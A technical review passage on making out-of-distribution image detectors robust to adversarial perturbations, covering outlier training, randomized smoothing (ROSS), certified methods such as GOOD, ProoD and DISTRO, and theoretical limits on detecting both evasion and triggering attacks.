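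This is why ATOM looks for hard outliers and RODEO generates outliers close to the familiar images. RODEO's results still varied widely with the data. In tests that treated one CIFAR-10 class as familiar and the other nine as novel, its average AUROC was 0.874 without an attack and 0.702 under 1,000 steps of PGD. The AUROC under attack ranged from 0.552 for the hardest class to 0.814 for the easiest.

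AROS depends less on this choice. When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced its artificial novel features with random noise, AUROC under attack on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pair fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. Adding real food photographs raised it to 0.816. But the artificial features must lie outside the clusters of familiar features. When they were drawn from much nearer the centre, AUROC fell to 0.530 under attack and 0.654 without an attack.

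Training on outliers can also make a detector harder to evade but easier to set off on purpose. In a small two-dimensional experiment, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that training on attacked outliers tightened the boundary around the familiar data, so smaller changes to familiar inputs could push them outside it.

#### Larger images and other kinds of data

Most of these results come from small CIFAR images, and the defences that seemed to work on them did not all work on larger ones. Mirzaei and Mathis tested ImageNet photographs with an attack budget of 4/255, half the budget used for CIFAR. ATD's AUROC under attack was between 0.126 and 0.175 on five collections of novel images. AROS did much better, at 0.681 to 0.753.

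Training also takes longer. The three stages of AROS took 30 hours for CIFAR-10 and 430 hours for ImageNet on a single graphics card. An operator may have to repeat the training whenever the familiar data change, for instance when a new product or type of scan comes into use.

The test closest to a practical application used brain scans from a study of Alzheimer's disease. The familiar scans came from people with normal cognition or only self-reported memory concerns, and the novel ones came from patients with Alzheimer's or milder cognitive impairment. Under attack, ATD's AUROC fell from 0.683 to 0.339 and AROS's fell from 0.809 to 0.617, so even AROS would often confuse attacked scans from the two groups.

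## Random smoothing and certified bounds

Adversarial training requires a new network, and PGD tests can show only which of the attempted attacks failed. Random smoothing keeps the existing network and scores many noisy copies of each input, in the hope that an attacker's change will not work on most of them. A certificate proves that no change up to a stated size can push the score past a stated bound. Random smoothing can also provide such a proof, but only for small changes.

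### How ROSS scores an input

Stoica and colleagues published ROSS in May 2026 as an add-on for detectors already in use. It takes any base score, such as softmax, energy or fDBD, and processes each input as follows:

1. It makes 25 copies of the input and adds random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each.
2. It computes the base score of every copy.
3. It takes the median of the 25 scores, S_med.
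4. It measures their spread by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from S_med.
5. It compares S_med with a gate, S₉₅, set so that 95% of familiar validation images have a median above it. Only inputs above the gate earn a bonus for stability.

The final score is

S_ROSS = min(S₉₅, S_med) + max(0, S_med − S₉₅) · (1 + λ/MAD),

where λ is 0.05. Suppose the gate is 10 and, to keep the example short, there are only five copies, with scores of 11, 11.5, 12, 12.5 and 14. The median is 12 and the MAD is 0.5, so the final score is 10 + 2 × 1.1 = 12.2. If the copies had agreed more closely, with a MAD of 0.05, the score would have been 14. An input with a median of 9 scores 9 however stable it is.

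The bonus is based on the expectation that scores vary less around familiar inputs than around novel ones. The gate is there because some very unusual images have low scores that hardly vary, and rewarding stability alone would make them look familiar.

If the operator uses S₉₅ as the detection threshold, the bonus never changes a decision, because it raises only scores that are already above the threshold. ROSS then accepts exactly the inputs that the plain median would accept, which Stoica and colleagues do not discuss. With GEN as the base score, ROSS nevertheless had a better FPR95 than the plain median on unaltered CIFAR-10 images (45.8% against 53.8%), so the threshold in the evaluation must have been higher than S₉₅. With fDBD, the version that held up best under attack, the bonus made no useful difference (40.3% against 40.1%), so most of that version's performance comes from the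 median.

### Results in both directions

The table shows AUROC on CIFAR-10 under 40 steps of PGD, with ROSS's FPR95 in brackets.

| Budget | fDBD, score lowered | ROSS with fDBD, score lowered | fDBD, score raised | ROSS with fDBD, score raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.762 | 0.810 (52.5%) | 0.695 | 0.810 (51.1%) |
| 4/255 | 0.589 | 0.743 (64.5%) | 0.435 | 0.746 (60.5%) |
| 8/255 | 0.355 | 0.591 (84.4%) | 0.179 | 0.588 (82.0%) |

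At 8/255, ROSS more than tripled the AUROC against evasion, but the detector still accepted 82% of the altered novel images. On CIFAR-100, ROSS did worse than chance whether the attack lowered scores (AUROC 0.426) or raised them (0.447).

Stoica and colleagues call this symmetric robustness. For fDBD on CIFAR-10, the two AUROC values are almost equal at every budget. With energy as the base score, they differ more at 8/255, where AUROC is 0.570 for lowering and 0.512 for raising.

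An operator could also face different amounts of trouble at the same AUROC, because the published results barely constrain how many altered familiar images would fall below a fixed threshold and be flagged. If ROSS accepts about 40% of unaltered novel images, an AUROC of 0.591 is compatible with flagging anywhere from 1% to 100% of the altered familiar ones.

### Why ODIN and PRO protect one side more than the other

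ROSS adds noise in random directions, whereas ODIN and PRO shift each input in a chosen direction before scoring it. ODIN raises the score, and PRO, from *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), lowers it. ODIN's shift partly undoes an attack that has lowered a familiar image's score, but it can also make familiar and out-of-distribution inputs harder to tell apart, so its effect on detection has to be measured. The table compares each method with a related score on CIFAR-100 at 4/255.

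| Score | AUROC, score lowered | AUROC, score raised |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.324 | 0.218 |
| ODIN | 0.278 | 0.314 |
| fDBD | 0.329 | 0.304 |
| PRO with fDBD | 0.388 | 0.284 |

ODIN did better than softmax against evasion and worse against triggering. PRO made fDBD worse against evasion and better against triggering. Stoica and colleagues swap ODIN's two results in their discussion. The values here follow their results table, which agrees with their argument that ODIN is weaker when an attacker lowers the score.

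One explanation is that a method has little effect on an image that an attack has already pushed as far as it can in the same direction. When PGD has already raised a novel image's score, ODIN's shift can raise it only a little more, but the shift still raises the scores of familiar images.

The asymmetry is a tendency that varies with the data. On CIFAR-10 at the same budget, PRO improved fDBD against both attacks, by 0.135 when the attack lowered scores and by 0.041 when it raised them. ODIN was slightly better than softmax against both attacks, but it also rescales the logits, so the difference does not isolate the effect of the shift.

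### The price of more noise

More noise makes an attack less effective, but it also hides the details that separate familiar from novel images. Stoica and colleagues varied the noise level on CIFAR-10 with GEN as the base score. The attack columns show AUROC at 8/255.

| Noise level | AUROC, no attack | FPR95, no attack | Score lowered | Score raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 32.2% | 0.448 | 0.189 |
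| 0.05 | 0.896 | 36.1% | 0.549 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 45.8% | 0.569 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 82.1% | 0.558 | 0.505 |

They chose a noise level of 0.1 and describe the loss in performance on unaltered images as minimal. But at 0.1 the detector accepts 13.6 percentage points more of the unaltered novel images than at the lowest noise level. At 0.25, an attack changes little, mainly because the detector hardly works even without one.

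The table also shows that the symmetry does not hold at every noise level. At the lowest level, AUROC was more than twice as high against score-lowering attacks as against score-raising ones. The near-equality at 0.1 therefore depends on tuning as well as on the design.

Computing time is a smaller concern because a graphics card can process the 25 copies together. In one test, the time per image rose from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

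### How well the attacks tested ROSS

The main tests of ROSS ran PGD against the base score, without the noise. PGD may then find a narrow peak where the base score is high but nearby scores are not. Adding noise moves most of the noisy copies off such a peak, so the median score drops. An attacker who knows about ROSS would instead look for a broad region of high scores, where most noisy copies also score high.

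The usual attack on a randomly smoothed detector is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random copies of the input at each step. Stoica and colleagues ran an EOT attack on ROSS and found it weaker than ordinary PGD, with ROSS's AUROC about 3 points higher under EOT and its FPR95 about 7 points lower. But they used CIFAR-10, five copies instead of 25, and a perturbation budget of 4/255, half the largest in the main tests. They do not say whether the attack raised or lowered the detector's score.

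They argue, citing Gao and colleagues, that EOT has no advantage at such low noise because averaging over random copies gives a less precise gradient. That may be right, but an attacker with full knowledge of ROSS can always use the change that ordinary PGD found, so an adaptive attack that does worse than PGD has not found the worst case. A stronger test would use 25 copies at 8/255, average the gradient over many more copies than that, and start from the changes PGD found.

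Stoica and colleagues report that black-box attacks could not reliably degrade ROSS at budgets up to 8/255, though they give no figures. They describe ROSS as a first line of defence and expect adversarially trained detectors to do better against stronger attacks.

### How a median can carry a guarantee

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proves a limit on how far an attacker can move the median of a score under Gaussian noise. The goal was to certify the boxes drawn around objects in photographs, but the result holds for any numerical output, including an OOD score.

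Their budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, ‖δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input values. Let Q_p(x) be the score that a share p of all noisy copies of x fall below, and let σ be the noise level. For every change shorter than r, the median score of the altered input lies between two percentiles of the original input's noisy scores:

Q_a(x) ≤ median score at x + δ ≤ Q_b(x), with a = Φ(−r/σ) and b = Φ(r/σ).

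Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If r equals σ, then a is about 16% and b about 84%.

The proof starts from the share of noisy copies that score below some level y. An attacker who alters the input shifts all the copies together by at most r. The share changes most when the inputs scoring below y are exactly those on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. A shift of r then changes a share of Φ(c) to Φ(c − r/σ) or Φ(c + r/σ), depending on its direction. Since no arrangement of scores can produce a larger change, the bound holds for any network.

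The upper bound applies to attacks that slip past the detector, and the lower bound applies to attacks that set it off. Suppose the threshold is 60 and r equals σ. If the 84th percentile of a novel image's noisy scores is 55, no change shorter than r can get the image accepted. If the 16th percentile of a familiar image's noisy scores is 63, no such change can set off the fallback.

Chiang and colleagues used the median because a few extreme scores can greatly shift a mean. A guarantee for the mean requires known limits on the base score, so it is useless if the score can be arbitrarily large. The percentile bound does not need these limits, so it suits energy scores and feature distances.

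#### Why the bound is too small for ROSS

Stoica and colleagues report no certificates for ROSS. ROSS makes the same decisions at the gate as the plain median, so the percentile bound would apply to them, but it would cover only tiny changes.

An attack that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 has a length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. If ROSS measures its noise on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, this length is about 17 times the noise level. The upper percentile in the bound would then differ from 100% by less than 10⁻⁶⁰, which is too little to estimate with any feasible number of noisy copies.

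With only 25 copies, the limit falls much further, to a length of 0.07, because b can be at most about 76% if we want to be 99.9% sure that the highest of the 25 scores is at or above the percentile b. Spread evenly over the image, a change of that length is about a third of one brightness step per value. Raising the noise to match an attack of 8/255 would not help, since detection had already almost failed at a noise level of 0.25.

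### Certificates for familiar and novel inputs

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, measured certificates against both slipping past the detector and setting it off. They studied Dirichlet-based models, which output a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single set of probabilities. A widely spread distribution indicates an unfamiliar input.

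They fixed a threshold on this spread, so the model either accepts or flags each input, and then took a majority vote over noisy copies. If a share p of the copies agree with the majority, no alteration shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the vote. This certifies accepted familiar images against triggering and flagged novel images against evasion.

The table shows results with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as the novel data. An image counts as certified only if the decision was also correct. The average certified length is in brackets.

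| Model and training | Noise level | Familiar images certified | Novel images certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriorNet, ordinary | 0.1 | 83.2% (0.26) | 3.7% (0.10) |
| PostNet, ordinary | 0.1 | 23.6% (0.17) | 99.3% (0.23) |
| PostNet, with noisy images | 0.1 | 63.3% (0.26) | 93.4% (0.26) |
| EvNet, with noisy images | 0.1 | 58.9% (0.27) | 92.9% (0.27) |
| EvNet, with noisy images | 0.5 | 63.9% (0.98) | 85.6% (0.81) |

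After ordinary training, the first two models each did well on one kind of image and badly on the other. Training on noisy images gave a better balance. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, the average lengths in the last row correspond to about 4.5/255 per value for familiar images and 3.7/255 for novel ones.

These are guarantees against triggering, but they leave out many familiar images. In the last row, more than a third of familiar images have no certificate as familiar, and the detector may flag many of them without any attack. Kopetzki and colleagues chose thresholds to maximise overall accuracy and did not hold the false-alarm rate near 5%.

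A certified decision can also be wrong. At a noise level of 0.1, the ordinary PostNet model gave certified but wrong answers for 74.9% of familiar images and certified correct answers for 23.6%. Most familiar images would therefore go to the fallback without any attack.

### Interval bounds and GOOD

A limit on Euclidean length fits poorly with a budget that lets each value change by a set number of brightness steps. Interval bounds work directly with the per-value budget and need no random copies. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) used them in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* for GOOD, a detector that relies on the largest softmax probability.

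The calculation begins with a range for every input value, from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and carries these ranges through the network one layer at a time. For a layer with weights W and constants b, the highest and lowest possible outputs are

upper = ReLU(W⁺ · upper_before + W⁻ · lower_before + b),

lower = ReLU(W⁺ · lower_before + W⁻ · upper_before + b).

W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As with a linear score, the sign of each weight determines the attacker's best direction for the corresponding input, and the upper bound is calculated as if every input moved that way.

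A unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂ outputs 0.7 for inputs of 0.5 and 0.3. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the output's upper bound is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0 and its lower bound is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4.

At the last layer, the same method gives an upper bound d_kl on the difference between any two logits, f_k − f_l. These differences determine the softmax probabilities, so the largest probability anywhere within the budget is at most

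max over k of 1 / Σ_l exp(−d_kl).

The term with l = k has a difference of zero. With ten classes and a bound of 0.5 on each of the other nine differences, the cap is 1/(1 + 9e^(−0.5)), or about 0.15. If each bound is 5, the cap is 0.94, which is of little use to a detector.

Interval bounds can be much too pessimistic. If two units both compute x, their difference is always zero, but the method treats the two ranges as independent and allows a difference of up to 2ε. Such errors grow from layer to layer. GOOD therefore trains the network to keep the bounds small on outliers as well as to classify familiar images. In one example, the trained network's confidence was guaranteed to stay below 22.7% (the lowest possible value is 10%) for every image within 0.01 of a photograph of a chimpanzee.

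Requiring low confidence around every outlier can be counterproductive, because the outlier collection for CIFAR-10 contains some pictures of CIFAR-10's own classes. GOOD₁₀₀ applies this worst-case requirement to all outliers, while GOOD₈₀ applies it only to the 80% in each batch that are easiest to bound.

GOOD₁₀₀'s guaranteed AUROC depended heavily on the task. With house numbers as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 photographs as the novel data, its AUROC was 0.997 without an attack, and its guaranteed AUROC was 0.981 at a budget of 0.03 (close to 8/255). With handwritten digits as familiar and letters as novel, its AUROC was 0.990 without an attack, and its guaranteed AUROC was 0.033 at a much larger budget of 0.3.

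### ProoD: a certified filter beside an ordinary classifier

GOOD has to certify the whole classifier, which restricts the network's design and lowers its accuracy. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided this with a method called ProoD. They trained a small separate network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability r(x) that an input is familiar, and applied interval bounds to this network alone. ProoD then combines it with an ordinary classifier's class probabilities cₖ(x):

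pₖ(x) = r(x) · cₖ(x) + (1 − r(x))/K.

When r(x) is low, all K classes get nearly equal combined probabilities, whatever the classifier predicts. Even if an attacker makes the classifier certain of one class, that class's combined probability is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · r_max, where r_max is the certified upper bound on r within the budget. With ten classes and an r_max of 0.4, the cap is 0.46.

Meinke and colleagues compared ProoD with GOOD models that they had retrained on the same outliers, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar set. To compute the guaranteed AUROC in the table, they scored each novel image at its certified upper bound and left the familiar images unaltered. No attack on the novel images within the budget can lower the real AUROC below this value. They trained for a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255, and also computed guarantees at 8/255.

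| Detector | Novel images | AUROC, no attack | Guaranteed at 0.01 | Guaranteed at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD₈₀ | CIFAR-100 | 0.767 | 0.471 | 0.375 |
| | House numbers | 0.908 | 0.434 | 0.386 |
| | Classrooms | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.576 |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | CIFAR-100 | 0.678 | 0.481 | 0.394 |
| | House numbers | 0.626 | 0.349 | 0.290 |
| | Classrooms | 0.849 | 0.746 | 0.676 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-100 | 0.898 | 0.461 | 0.392 |
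| | House numbers | 0.983 | 0.533 | 0.469 |
| | Classrooms | 1.000 | 0.583 | 0.502 |

ProoD's guarantees are similar to GOOD's, but ProoD performs much better on unaltered images and keeps the classifier's accuracy at 95.0%, compared with about 87% for GOOD. GOOD₁₀₀ did somewhat better against CIFAR-100 in the original GOOD tests, which used different outliers. It scored 0.700 without an attack and had a guaranteed score of 0.542.

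A guaranteed AUROC near 0.5 is low, but it is far above the AUROC of undefended detectors, which falls almost to zero under attack at the same budget. At a budget of 0.01, the strongest attacks that Meinke and colleagues tried brought ProoD's AUROC to within 1.4 points of its guarantee, so a loose bound explains little of why the guarantee is low.

Their attack on ATOM gives some support to the case for proof. They attacked the published CIFAR-10 model with a budget of 0.01, smaller than the 8/255 Chen and colleagues had trained it for. The gradient of a hardened detector can be exactly zero around a novel image, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow, so they started from several altered versions of each image and added an attack that needs no gradients. The model's AUROC fell to 0.144 on CIFAR-100 and 0.086 on house numbers.

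#### What the guarantee means at a fixed threshold

An operator needs to know how many novel images the detector is certain to flag, and the certificates guarantee almost none. On CIFAR-10, ProoD's guaranteed FPR95 was between 99.9% and 100%, and it was 100% for both GOOD models. The proofs therefore could not rule out that nearly every altered novel image would pass.

The guaranteed AUROC can be high even when the detector's threshold is too low to guarantee that it rejects novel images, because most familiar images have very high confidence. A novel image whose confidence is guaranteed not to exceed 0.94 still ranks below a familiar image at 0.99, which raises the guaranteed AUROC. But the threshold has to be low enough to accept the less certain familiar images too, so it may be far below 0.94.

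ProoD's settings add to the problem. To preserve detection on unaltered images, Meinke and colleagues multiplied the discriminator's odds that an input is familiar by e³, or about 20. This change raises an r_max of 0.4 to 0.93 and the cap on the combined confidence from 0.46 to 0.94. Used alone and without this change, the discriminator had a guaranteed FPR95 of 85% to 98%, but its AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-100 images was only 0.629.

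#### Why these certificates do not cover triggering

GOOD and ProoD put an upper limit on the confidence around novel images but no lower limit on the confidence around familiar ones. Meinke and colleagues deliberately left familiar images out, because making a detector robust around them usually reduces accuracy. They also argue that some small changes could make a familiar image so atypical that the detector should flag it.

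An operator with a limited number of reviewers may not accept that argument. An attacker trying to set off ProoD also has two targets, since lowering either the discriminator's r or the classifier's confidence lowers the combined score.

Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, report results that suggest how vulnerable one-sided defences can be. When they attacked in-distribution images with perturbations of 2/255, ATOM's accuracy fell from 92.3% to zero. They attribute the drop to ATOM's outlier class responding to any slight change.

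### Combining noise and interval bounds

Franco and colleagues developed DISTRO, which adds a diffusion model to ProoD. This network, trained to remove noise from images, cleans each input before classification. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a budget of 0.01, DISTRO's average AUROC under attack was 0.832, compared with 0.642 for ProoD. The guaranteed AUROC for that budget stayed at about 0.60, because DISTRO uses ProoD's discriminator. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the randomness in the cleaning step makes standard attacks less effective, so some of the measured gain may disappear under a better attack.

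They also proposed a certificate for any classifier, based on its average output under noise. If the largest average class probability is p and p exceeds one half, then for changes shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) it stays below

p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p).

This bound is weak in practice. It is 0.80 for p = 0.6, but it exceeds 1 once p passes about 0.66, and so no longer limits a probability. The permitted length of the change also varies from image to image, so the certificate has no fixed perturbation budget.

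Franco and colleagues gave a score of zero to every image they could not certify, including novel images on which the classifier had low confidence. The resulting "guaranteed" AUROC, 0.890 for DISTRO, is therefore not comparable with the values for GOOD and ProoD. ATOM reached 0.972 by this measure, although its AUROC under a real attack at 0.01 was 0.447.

DISTRO certifies the predicted class of 82.8% of familiar images at a noise level of 0.12. This does not guarantee that the detector will still accept those images under attack, because the confidence can fall below the threshold even when the class stays the same.

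### A 2026 certificate for detectors that keep learning

Some detectors update their model of familiar data while in use, which attackers can exploit. If the detector stores novel inputs as familiar, it gradually learns to accept more of them. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) presents WARDEN, a detector with certified limits on how many novel inputs enter its store and how often it flags familiar inputs.

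The test moved each novel input's features towards those of its nearest familiar neighbour, by up to 90% of the distance. WARDEN's certificates held at every strength across 360 runs. When WARDEN ran without its check on what to store, at least 91% of the stored examples were novel inputs.

But the share of novel inputs that WARDEN flagged fell from 61.5% to 0.4% as the attack grew stronger. The altered inputs stayed out of the store and still passed the detector. The certificate also assumes that the attacker cannot alter familiar inputs, so it limits false alarms caused by a corrupted store but does not protect against attacks that alter familiar inputs to set off the detector.

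## Limits that proofs place on any detector

A certificate describes one trained detector, but other proofs apply to every detector because they depend only on the distances between inputs and the size of the attacker's budget. They show that no detector can stop both evasion and triggering when familiar and novel inputs lie close together. How much this matters depends on how close real familiar and novel inputs are and how much harm a needless referral does.

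### Why two nearby inputs cause a conflict

Take a familiar input x and a novel input x′ that differ by at most 2ε in every value. Their midpoint, m = (x + x′)/2, differs from each of them by at most ε, so an attacker can turn either one into m. A fixed detector always treats m the same way:

- if it accepts m, an evasion attack that starts from x′ succeeds;
- if it flags m, a triggering attack that starts from x succeeds.

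Suppose each input is a single number, with a familiar input at 0, a novel one at 0.05 and a budget of 0.03. The attacker can move the familiar input anywhere from −0.03 to 0.03 and the novel one anywhere from 0.02 to 0.08, so both can reach the midpoint, 0.025. A detector that accepts everything below 0.025 fails in both directions, because the attacker can move the novel input to 0.02, where it is accepted, and the familiar one to 0.03, where it is flagged. Lowering the cut-off to 0.02 stops the evasion attack but makes the triggering attack easier.

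Randomizing the detector doesn't remove the conflict. If a detector accepts m with probability q, the evasion attack succeeds with probability q and the triggering attack with probability 1 − q, so the two add up to 100%. But the proof assumes that the detector receives only the altered input, so a detector with a second sensor that the attacker cannot reach could still distinguish the two cases.

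Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, worked out the exact limit for whole collections of inputs. Their theorem concerns classifiers with two classes, which can be "familiar" and "novel". Match familiar inputs with novel ones so that the two inputs in each pair have a point that both can reach, and use no input twice. If the largest possible matching covers a share M of each class, then for every detector

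evasion success rate + triggering success rate ≥ M,

and the best possible detector achieves equality. With ten familiar and ten novel inputs and at most four such pairs, the two success rates add up to at least 40%.

The limit depends on the number of pairs, which can be much smaller than the number of inputs with a close neighbour. If one novel input lies near four familiar ones, they form only one pair. The best detector then accepts everything in the contested area, so an attacker can get the novel input accepted but can't get any of the four familiar ones flagged. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, also used matching to compute the best possible attack. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends such bounds to many classes and to other ways of scoring errors.

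### How far apart real images are

The conflict disappears if every familiar input is more than 2ε from every novel one. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether classes in common image collections are this far apart. For each image, they found the closest image with a different label and recorded the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

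| Collection | Usual budget ε | Twice the budget | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances exceed twice the usual budget, apart from a few exceptions in the raw data. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels, and Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. The margin for SVHN is narrow, since a budget of 12/255 would be enough to perturb the two closest images from different classes into the same image.

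Yang and colleagues then proved that classes separated in this way allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. The same construction gives a detector:

S(x) = distance to the nearest novel input − distance to the nearest familiar input,

which accepts x when the score is positive. Suppose the two kinds are more than 2ε apart. A familiar input that an attacker moves by at most ε is still within ε of a familiar input and more than ε from every novel one, so the detector accepts it. The same reasoning protects novel inputs.

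This is a good reply to the claim that the midpoint argument shows robust detection is impossible. It also suggests that geometry does not explain why undefended detectors accept nearly all altered images at 8/255. Yang and colleagues blamed training methods for the similar gap in classifiers, after finding that robustly trained networks did much worse on test images than on training images.

The reply is weaker for novelty detection than for classification, because Yang and colleagues measured distances between classes in the same dataset, and novel inputs come from outside it. Nobody can list all the novel inputs a system might receive, so the distance from the familiar data to the nearest one can't be measured, and the detector described above can't be built. An attacker can also search for a novel input unusually close to the familiar data.

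Such inputs differ only faintly from familiar ones, as measured by the largest change to any pixel. Adding a small, bright object to the corner of a photograph takes it far from the original by this measure, because a few pixels change a lot. A thin haze over the whole image, or a faint early lesion on a scan, may change every pixel by at most 0.05. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can then turn either the altered image or its familiar counterpart into the same image midway between them.

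The conflict also arises when a familiar image can be changed gradually into a novel one. Suppose a developer adds haze to a photograph in steps that change each pixel by at most 0.01. If the clear photograph is familiar and the final one is novel, then somewhere in the series a familiar image must be followed by a novel one. These two images are at most 0.01 apart, so the conflict applies to them at any budget of 0.005 or more. Mistakes at this border are often harmless, because a model may handle an almost familiar image well. They are more serious when a faint difference, such as a lesion, changes the right decision.

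The distances were also measured on samples, and collecting more images can only reduce the smallest distance. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their measurements do not establish separation for the full range of possible images. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) nevertheless treats separation as a general property of real-world image data. It defines the distance between classes as 2r and puts r at three to seven times the usual budget. In the measurements for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the full distance 2r is about three to seven times the budget, so r is half that. A safety argument that used the paper's figure for r would overstate the margin by a factor of two.

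### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time does not matter, a detector that withstands image alterations up to a given size can be turned into a classifier that withstands alterations up to half that size. Many developers have assumed that detecting an altered image is easier than classifying it correctly, but the proof limits this advantage to a factor of two in the size of the alteration.

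His detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust around a familiar input x up to distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct class or rejects it. From any such detector, he built a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the received input. If it gives a class, return that class.
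2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 for an input that the detector accepts, and return the class it gives there.

The search always finds an input that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the original x, which is within ε/2 of the altered input. Whatever the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, where the detector never gives a wrong class, so the answer is correct.

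For example, suppose a detector is robust up to a distance of 0.06 around a familiar input at 0, and an attacker moves that input to 0.03. If the detector rejects the moved input, the classifier searches from 0 to 0.06 for a point the detector accepts. The detector accepts at least the point 0, and it gives the correct class at every point it accepts in this range. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

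The search is far too slow on a large network to give a practical classifier. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argued that a lack of data had limited robust classifiers more than a lack of computing time. He therefore used the proof to check published claims about detectors. A claim that a detector reaches a certain accuracy at ε implies that a slow classifier can reach the same accuracy at ε/2. He could then compare that accuracy with the accuracy of the best classifiers of the time.

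For 12 of 14 defences, the implied classifier was far more robust than any known one. He calculated a robust accuracy of at least 81% on CIFAR-10 at 20/255 from the results that Lee and colleagues published for their Mahalanobis detector. The best known classifier reached 59%, even at the smaller 10/255. Another CIFAR-10 defence implied 75% accuracy against changes of length 1.45, where the best known result was 30%. Most of these defences had been tested only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector, so he considered weak testing a likelier explanation than 12 unnoticed advances in robust classification.

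Certified results fitted the proof much better. One certified classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separately developed certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust up to ε, which rejects any input that has a differently classified point within ε/2. The detector may reject more unaltered inputs, because it makes an error on any clean input where the classifier was not robust. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) later assumed attackers and defenders with limited computing power in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, and found that detecting attacks and correcting for them are equivalent for classification, but not for a generative task.

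#### What carries over to novelty detection

The detector in the proof looks for altered versions of familiar inputs, so a robust one may still accept a novel input. The proof's definition of robustness also doesn't penalize a detector for rejecting an altered input. A detector that accepted clean images and rejected every image with a single altered pixel would be perfectly robust by this definition, but an attacker could set it off by changing one pixel.

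The proof does apply to a system that can answer "familiar", "novel" or "tampered". At the meeting point 0.025 in the earlier example, this system can answer "tampered", and then neither attack produces a wrong label. According to the theorem, if such a system is robust up to ε, then there is a slow two-way detector that is robust up to ε/2. As with any detector of altered images, the "tampered" answer stops a triggering attack only if the inputs that receive it do not go to the usual fallback.

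An ordinary OOD detector can answer only "in-distribution" or "out-of-distribution", so it does not benefit from the factor of two. The proof also works only for distance measures in which two changes of size ε/2 never add up to more than ε. Tramèr pointed out that the usual measure for a sticker or patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, lacks this property.

### The price of abstaining on clean inputs

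A system that rejects everything can never give an attacker a wrong answer, so a useful theory has to charge for some rejections. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, charged for rejecting unaltered inputs only. They studied a classifier that abstains on every input within a distance γ of its decision boundary. Let F(t) be the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong or that lie less than t from the boundary. They proved that

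clean error = F(γ) and error under attack ≤ F(ε − γ).

With a budget of 8 steps and γ = 2, the clean error is F(2) and the error under attack is at most F(6). Raising γ to 4 makes both the clean error and the bound under attack F(4), so the classifier abstains on more clean inputs and is harder to mislead.

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that the trade-off exists however a designer chooses the region of abstention. They kept the boundary between two classes fixed and defined two errors:

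- the nominal error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on;
- the adversarial error is the share of altered inputs that it answers wrongly.

Enlarging the region where the classifier abstains raises the first error and lowers the second. The proof compares the original region with the enlarged one. In the added part, the classifier now abstains on unaltered inputs it used to classify correctly and on altered inputs it used to get wrong.

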